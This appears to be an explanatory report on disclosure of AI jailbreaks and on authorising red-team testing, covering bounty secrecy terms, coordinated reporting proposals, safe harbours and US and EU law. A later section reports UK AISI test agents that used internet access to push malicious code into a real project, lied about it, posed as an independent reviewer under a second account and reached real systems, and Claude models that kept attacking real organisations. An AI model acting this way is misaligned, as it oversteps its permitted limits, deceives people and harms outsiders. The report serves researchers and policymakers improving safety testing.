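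A jailbreak may still work on other models or in a reworded form after a company fixes it, which is a reason to withhold the prompt for longer. But that doesn't explain why a researcher should need permission to say that the jailbreak existed and how long the fix took.

The rules also make it unclear what researchers may do with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Under the NDAs, reporting it to one company may prevent them from telling the others. So the jailbreaks that work on the most models could go unfixed the longest, unless the first company shares the report with the others.

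Anthropic's cyber programme has none of these restrictions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the government forced it to act. The timing supports this explanation, but there are other possible ones. Security researchers already expect to publish the flaws they find, and a company that demanded permanent silence might receive few reports. Damage from a cyber jailbreak may also be easier to contain, because a software vendor can patch a vulnerability that a model has revealed faster than anyone can protect people against a pathogen.

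Some researchers are refusing the terms. On Hacker News, a technology forum, most reactions to OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 were critical. Commenters objected that researchers who sign have no recourse if the company rejects their work, and that people outside the programme have nowhere to report a jailbreak. One wrote that the subject suited them well but that the NDA was "a lot to ask". A forum thread can't show how many capable people stayed away. Anyone who did would be free to publish on social media instead.

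### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. These programmes cover conventional security flaws, such as a bug that gives someone access to another user's account.

Google's stated reason is that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks people to use the reporting tools inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. One is a thumbs-down button that sends no acknowledgement and offers labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, where Google warns that it may take no action. Both are for reporting a particular reply, with no place to explain the method that produced it. A ten-round attack like those in ADVERSA would be almost impossible to report this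 way.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's reason, saying some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports both sides. Anthropic built a classifier against the Amazon technique in under three weeks, so a developer can act quickly on a specific report. But the classifier blocked harmless requests more often, and Anthropic says making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Google may be right that the underlying weakness needs long-term work, but that is a poor reason to have no way to receive reports of particular attacks, which a developer can block in the meantime.

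SpaceXAI's bounty terms direct people with "model issues" to an email address. Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful replies, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

Publishing the prompt to force a repair would have given it to anyone who wanted a chemical weapon, but keeping quiet left the model open to anyone else who found the same attack. He also had no way to know whether the company had read his email. With an ordinary software flaw, a researcher can set a deadline and publish when it passes. The threat to publish isn't credible when publication could help someone commit mass murder, so the developer has little reason to hurry.

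Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of developers' silence about jailbreak reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its model's risks could later help someone prove negligence, which gives companies a reason not to acknowledge reports. This is plausible, but the essay offers no evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason, and outsiders could not tell such a case from one where the company lacked the staff to reply.

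Even well-connected researchers struggle to get developers to fix the problems they report. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, tests models for many leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act.

In its Summer 2026 Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment. That category includes much more than disclosure, and the grades don't show that two of the three companies pay for some jailbreak reports while the third excludes them.

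### Narrower secrecy and a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that developers could make immediately.

Limited NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful replies. But researchers could tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

A biologist or security expert should be able to tell from a developer's published grading criteria whether a jailbreak counts as severe. Researchers could appeal a grade to an independent expert. The company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

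Some bounties run for only a month or two and cover one product or type of attack. Permanent programmes would cover a wide range of harms.

One proposal is for developers to exchange jailbreaks and defences regularly. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information on threats, and the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement. SpaceXAI, whose model did worst in FAR.AI's tests, isn't a member, so the exchange may not reach it.

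The limited NDA is close to the approach of MLCommons, which published general results for its benchmark but withheld the prompts. As with the benchmark, readers couldn't check a researcher's claim or a company's claim to have fixed the problem. That is a drawback because the researcher gains if the finding seems severe and the company gains if it seems minor.

Their longer-term proposal, an independent clearing house for jailbreak reports, could help with this. It would check submitters' identities and grade each report on a common scale, with outside specialists assessing the model's replies. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time and set a deadline for repairs. After that, it would help researchers publish under their own names and pay them from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model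 had, how severe they were and how long the repairs took.

A persuasion researcher could then send one report to all the affected companies and have someone other than the developer assess it. The proposal leaves some difficult questions open:

- **When a jailbreak is fixed.** Because repairs are often partial, the clearing house would have to choose a threshold, such as no more than one success in 100 attempts. Otherwise, its repair times would mean little.
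- **How to keep the reports safe.** A collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be extremely valuable to attackers.
- **Who would use it.** Identity checks would help keep out people looking for dangerous material, but they might also put off skilled researchers who work under pseudonyms.
- **Who pays.** Developers that fund the bounties might press for lower severity ratings, so the graders would need protection from them.

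Immediate notice to governments is probably the hardest part to agree on after the Fable 5 suspension. Governments need to know about serious threats, and a company shouldn't be able to use an NDA to hide one. But a report of what Anthropic considers a minor jailbreak led to an order that cut off every user from its best public model for more than two weeks. If developers expect that to happen again, they will have more reason to avoid written reports. Agreed severity ratings would reduce the risk if governments used them to decide when to act. The clearing house could also finish its first assessment before sending a report to officials, unless an attack was already under way.

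### CERT/CC and FLARE-AI

The clearing house is modeled on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken reports of software vulnerabilities, worked with all the affected vendors on fixes, and then arranged publication. No single vendor controls the report, so none can suppress it indefinitely.

AI researchers can already use part of this system. In July 2026, researchers at six American universities released FLARE-AI, free, open-source software that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities directly to CERT/CC for coordination. A researcher no longer has to find the right contact at each company, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have often been able to do only through personal connections.

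Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part. It provides a route for reports, but it can't make a company that excludes jailbreaks from its own programme respond to a report sent through CERT/CC. In software, researchers and coordinators can pressure an unresponsive vendor by publishing the flaw. For a severe jailbreak, they could instead publish the company's name, the date of the report and whether the company had replied, much as Project Zero's trial alerts do. This would pressure the company without giving attackers the prompt or naming the technique.

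## Permission to test and what makes an evaluation authorised

A researcher who reports a jailbreak has often broken the developer's rules to find it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers prohibited jailbreaking in their terms of service, which let them close a researcher's account or take legal action. They asked developers to promise not to do either in response to good-faith testing. The paper's 23 authors include Yi Zeng, who led the work on persuasive adversarial prompts, and Patrick Chao, who led the work on JailbreakBench.

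### Evidence that researchers hold back

Longpre and colleagues argue that the terms discourage useful research by making researchers fear the consequences. They knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, which concerns copyright, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account without warning or explanation after he showed that its image generator had what he called a plagiarism problem. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

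The evidence on lawsuits is less direct. Companies have used computer-crime and copyright law against security researchers, and OpenAI claimed in court that the New York Times hacked its model to gather evidence for a copyright case. Neither example involves an AI developer suing someone for testing the safety of its model.

The paper also summarises informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting their own work, or chose milder attacks than the ones they thought important. They were also unsure whether to publish their prompts and methods, and some shared findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who gave up on safety research. That could make the problem look smaller than it is, but the participants already wanted the rules changed, which could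 make it look larger. The evidence shows that suspensions happened and that researchers worried about them, but it gives no estimate of how much research was lost.

Fear of account suspension may affect which models researchers test. Llama models were popular for red teaming because researchers could run them on their own computers, without an account that could be suspended. Many of the persuasion results come from Llama 2 and other downloadable models, even in studies published years after those models were released. Researchers also have reason to choose these models because they are cheaper to use and make results easier to reproduce, so fear of suspension is only part of the explanation.

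### What the 2024 proposal promises

The proposal has two parts. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer publishes rules for testing and makes four promises to anyone who follows them:

- It will not sue them under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) for getting around technical protections.
- It will treat their research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.
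- It will waive any terms of use that would prohibit the research.
- If someone else takes legal action against them, it will make known that they acted in good faith.

In return for permission to test, researchers test only the systems in scope and promptly report what they find. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

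Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour that doesn't require researchers to get approval in advance. They would settle disputes by asking whether the researcher followed the rules, and they insist that the company must not be the only judge of that. At the time, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for conventional security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith.

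These duties would exclude some published studies from the protection. Owiredu-Ashley told no developer about the ADVERSA jailbreaks before publication because the pretexts were already well known. The proposed duty to report has no exception for familiar techniques, so Owiredu-Ashley could have lost the protection by not reporting them.

The technical safe harbour deals with account suspensions. Developers would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers who follow the rules, and would reinstate any they had suspended by mistake. They could delegate vetting to universities or non-profits, which would give approved researchers access through traceable keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Developers could instead keep control of access but offer an appeals process with published criteria, a deadline and reasons for each decision.

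One objection is that attackers would pose as researchers. This matters little for the legal promise, which protects only people who can later justify what they did. It matters more for the technical promise, because an attacker may have received a dangerous reply long before anyone reviews the account. Vetting researchers in advance reduces that risk but creates gatekeepers. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies might choose only a few partners and exclude their critics.

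Neither promise protects anyone from prosecution, because a company cannot waive the criminal law. Some material, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to generate even as a test.

### The flaw report and the coordination centre

The follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), has 34 authors from academia, industry and non-profits. Longpre and Appel summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They distinguish first-party testing by the developer's own staff, second-party testing by contractors, and third-party testing by people with no contract. The follow-up paper is mainly about third-party testing.

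A researcher would first complete a standard flaw report. The report identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies the flaw violates, and includes tags to help the developer set priorities. If the flaw is a harmful reply, the report should also include how often relevant prompts produce one.

The developer would provide a reporting interface where researchers could stay anonymous and still answer questions while the developer reproduced the flaw. An ordinary email address doesn't allow this. The developer would also publish rules of conduct and promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken them. This promise is stronger than one to protect good-faith research because it gives the researcher the benefit of the doubt.

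A Disclosure Coordination Center would then send the report to everyone affected, including model developers, hosting services, companies that build apps on the model and government agencies. The centre would set a delay before the public learned of the flaw, and could extend it if repairs took longer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave later proposed a clearing house that would do much the same, but would also grade reports and pay researchers.

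### What developers have adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat ambiguous. Nearly a year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

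Companies can now adopt ready-made wording from HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". This is broad enough for most persuasion studies. The company exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms and agrees not to sue or report the researcher. If someone else takes legal action, the company also agrees to confirm, on request, that the researcher acted in good faith.

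The statement omits some of what Longpre and colleagues asked for. It doesn't commit the company to restoring suspended accounts or offering an appeal, and it doesn't specify who decides whether research was in good faith. It also applies only to research reported to the company while the programme is active, so a study published without being reported first might not qualify.

It is less clear how many AI developers have adopted the wording. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* says companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles, but it names none that have done so. It also says OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside research. For example, OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work.

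Anthropic's general disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That limit is sensible for an ordinary security flaw, where one successful attack is enough proof. But a team measuring an attack success rate has to continue after the first success, so permission to prove that a weakness exists may not cover its work.

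Bounties also vary in what they cover. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risk factors, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Meta excludes jailbreaks. Both could be right if the bounties cover other routes to catastrophic harm, but a researcher with a jailbreak would need to know before starting whether jailbreaks are covered.

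The reporting proposals have made more progress. In April 2025 the second paper's team was planning a prototype website for flaw reports and discussing a pilot of the coordination centre, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). FLARE-AI can now help researchers report their findings, though it can't authorise the testing that produces them.

### Four meanings of "authorised"

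Researchers often describe a test as authorised without saying who authorised it. The word can mean at least four things:

- **A contract with the developer.** The developer agrees to a particular test by a particular team. Gray Swan AI gave this kind of permission when Li and colleagues attacked its closed defence. In 2024 the US government's AI safety institute signed testing agreements with two developers, as announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.
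- **Published terms or a safe harbour.** The developer gives permission in advance to anyone who follows its rules.
- **Legal permission.** No law prohibits the test, or a law expressly allows it. A developer's consent can help to establish this, but it doesn't make illegal content legal.
- **Control of one's own copy.** The team runs an open-weight model on its own machines and needs nobody's account or server.

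Suppose a university team wants to know whether persuasion can get a company's newest chatbot to write a fraudulent letter. The team buys ordinary access to the company's developer interface and runs a tool on the scale Zeng and colleagues used, with up to 400 messages for each of 50 requests, or up to 20,000 in all.

| Meaning of "authorised" | Test through the commercial interface | Same test on a downloaded model |
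|---|---|---|
| Contract | No. Buying access is not a testing agreement | Usually unnecessary |
| Published terms or safe harbour | No, if the usage policy bans requests for help with fraud. Yes, if a safe harbour waives the ban and the team follows its rules | Depends on the model's licence |
| Legal permission | Probably, if the team uses its own account and never sends the letter to anyone, though the law is not fully settled | Probably, within the same limits on illegal content |
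| Control of one's own copy | No | Yes |

The team could therefore act lawfully and still lose its account. A safe harbour would solve that problem for the target, but the tool also needs an attacker and a judge. If a second company hosts the attacker and a third hosts the judge, the team will be using one service to write thousands of manipulative messages and the other to read thousands of harmful replies. The target's developer can't waive the other companies' terms, and HackerOne's statement explicitly excludes third-party systems. The simplest solution is to run open-weight models as the attacker and judge, though they may perform worse.

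Even a downloaded model comes with conditions on its use. Longpre and colleagues note that Meta could revoke the right to use Llama 2, and that the model's licence ended if someone used its outputs in intellectual property litigation.

### The law in the United States and the European Union

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation or beyond the access granted, and allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the second offence covers entering parts of a system that are closed to the user, but not misusing access the user already has. For a paying customer, sending forbidden prompts therefore looks more like breach of contract than hacking. The court left open whether written terms alone can close off part of a system.

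Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy defines good-faith security research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a prompt that makes a chatbot give the wrong answer about a singer's nationality may not reveal either. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing.

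Copyright law is also a concern because section 1201 of the DMCA prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Cohen and Sherrets recall in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne supported an exemption for good-faith AI research. The US Copyright Office recommended against a proposed exemption in October 2024. It concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would not have prevented account suspensions.

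New state laws do little to change this. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states, four of which had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates liability or a safe harbour for researchers. Disclose.io is concerned that requiring large developers to reduce the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks gives them another reason to block security questions without checking whether the person asking has permission. It presents this as an inference and notes that developers were already refusing such requests.

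Of the seven states, only Connecticut includes lack of permission in its definition of a cyberattack, which requires access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization". An authorised security test therefore falls outside the risk that developers must plan for. But the law doesn't stop a developer from treating the test as misuse.

A federal law could create a class of approved testers. Anthropic has shared with members of Congress a draft bill that would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department regularly review the largest developers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill is an early private draft and one of several competing proposals. Registration would help professional evaluators, but not necessarily a student testing a chatbot from an ordinary account.

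The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to attack those models. Criminal liability depends on national law. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who break through a security measure to enter a computer system without permission, except in minor cases. It is uncertain whether persuading a chatbot would count as breaking through a security measure.

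The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a safe harbour. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to models with systemic risk. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

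That combines both parts of the 2024 proposal with a deadline for publication. However, the code is voluntary and protects evaluators who have access under it, so the university team with an ordinary paid account may not qualify.

### What to put in writing

The law and published terms leave so much unclear that a team testing a commercial model should get a written agreement if it can. For a persuasion tool, the agreement should cover at least the following.

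| Subject | What the agreement should settle |
|---|---|
| Targets | The exact model versions, interface and dates; whether the team has separate permission for the attacker, the judge and any cloud host |
| Harm categories | Which kinds of request the tool may make, and which it must never make because a reply could be illegal or too dangerous to hold |
| Accounts | Which accounts the developer will exempt from suspension, and who may use them |
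| Query limits | The maximum number of messages in total and per minute, and whether the tool may continue after its first success |
| Data storage | Where the team keeps the traces, who can read them, when the team deletes them, and whether either side may train a model on them |
| Stop conditions | What ends a run, such as a real person's data or a reply above an agreed level of harm; who can stop it, at any hour |
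| Third parties | Which people and services the tool must not contact, which network addresses it may reach, and who warns outsiders if something goes wrong |
| Publication rights | What the team may publish immediately, what it must hold back and for how long, and who settles disputes |

The developer and the researchers should agree on what can be published before anyone knows the results. Once testing has found an embarrassing weakness, the developer has a reason to call every detail sensitive, and the researchers have a reason to exaggerate how much it matters. An agreement could let the researchers publish success rates, numbers of trials and model versions on a fixed date, but require them to withhold working prompts and full traces until the developer has had time to respond. The developer could comment on a draft or ask for a short delay, but it should not have a veto over the aggregate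 results. Researchers who leave this until later may have to accept conditions like those of OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks, where the secrecy terms cover all findings.

The limits on messages and harm categories protect the researchers too. In the developer's monitoring software, 20,000 attempts to obtain a fraudulent letter look like an attack. If the agreement describes the test in advance, staff can tell it from a real attack and see when the tool has gone beyond what they approved.

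### A test that reached people outside the agreement

In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, showed how much the clause on third parties matters. AISI was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, some of the agents used their internet access to target real people and organisations.

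In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Willison (2026) quotes details from AISI's technical report. The agent had found the project by searching GitHub and seems to have mistaken it for part of the challenge. It submitted a code change and emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, timing that message so the two accounts would not look coordinated.

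A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. But another person had opened the code in an isolated environment to examine it, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

AISI had the model developers' permission to test their models. Country News reported that it gets access under voluntary agreements with them. As a trusted testing partner, it could also switch off their cyber filters. But the developers couldn't consent on behalf of GitHub or the software maintainers, and GitHub later confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms.

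AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under realistic conditions. It hadn't told them not to contact people or use deception, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going outside the intended limits. This mistake explains only part of the behaviour, since agents did the same in some runs where the task was set up correctly.

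AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Judging by its figures, these were nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The nine can't be treated as independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that the people involved were real. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, but one case is enough to show that a test agreement needs to cover contact with outsiders.

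A written ban alone would not have been enough. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes an earlier case in which Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a contractor had misconfigured the test environment. Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. One model recognised that it was attacking real systems and carried on. Only the newest of the three models decided to stop, and even it went further than Anthropic would have wanted.

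The team therefore has to build the limits into the network. Most persuasion tools need to reach only the attacker, target and judge, so the team can block every other address. If a study needs an agent that can browse or send email, the team can give it simulated websites and inboxes. AISI now plans to justify internet access for each test, monitor runs as they happen and check that the agent can complete the task in the intended way.

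A stop condition is of little use unless someone is watching for the event that should trigger it. AISI's monitoring detected the incident only because the agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of that alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

### What an "authorised use only" notice can do

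Many developers of attack tools ask users to run them only with permission. Fang and colleagues, for example, describe Jailbreak Foundry as supporting authorised red teaming. A notice in a tool's instructions can remind honest users to get permission, and it gives a university or employer a clear rule to enforce. It can also support the developer's claim that the tool was meant for research.

A request in a persuasion tool's instructions to test only with permission provides no way to check who has permission or to stop anyone from downloading the tool. It can't grant permission either, because the tool's author has no authority over the chatbots that users will attack. The request may not be legally binding. If the tool's licence allows almost any use, as the MIT licence on Leite and colleagues' attack code does, a user can reasonably rely on the licence.

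Putting the restriction in the licence gives the author more power to enforce it, for example by asking a hosting site to remove copies from users who break the terms, or by suing a user who can be identified. But someone using the tool for fraud is unlikely to worry about a copyright claim, and the author will rarely find out about the misuse. The licence on Zeng and colleagues' jailbreak data has the same weakness. A licence that restricts use may also fall outside the usual definition of open source, which could discourage the researchers most likely to respect it.

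The notice would be more useful if it defined "authorised". It could tell users to get written permission from the operator of every hosted model they use, including the attacker and judge, or to run the models themselves. It could also warn them not to let the tool contact anyone outside the test. By default, the tool could connect only to models on the user's own machine and have a low message limit. Anyone who can edit the code can change these defaults, but they would still prevent accidental misuse.

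An author who wants to enforce the restriction has to keep control of the tool. The author could run a trained attacker as a service instead of releasing it, and could then ask users for proof of permission, limit the number of messages and close the accounts of users who break the rules. Running the service costs money and makes the author responsible for storing other people's attack traces. It also makes other researchers depend on the author for access, much as they now depend on AI developers.
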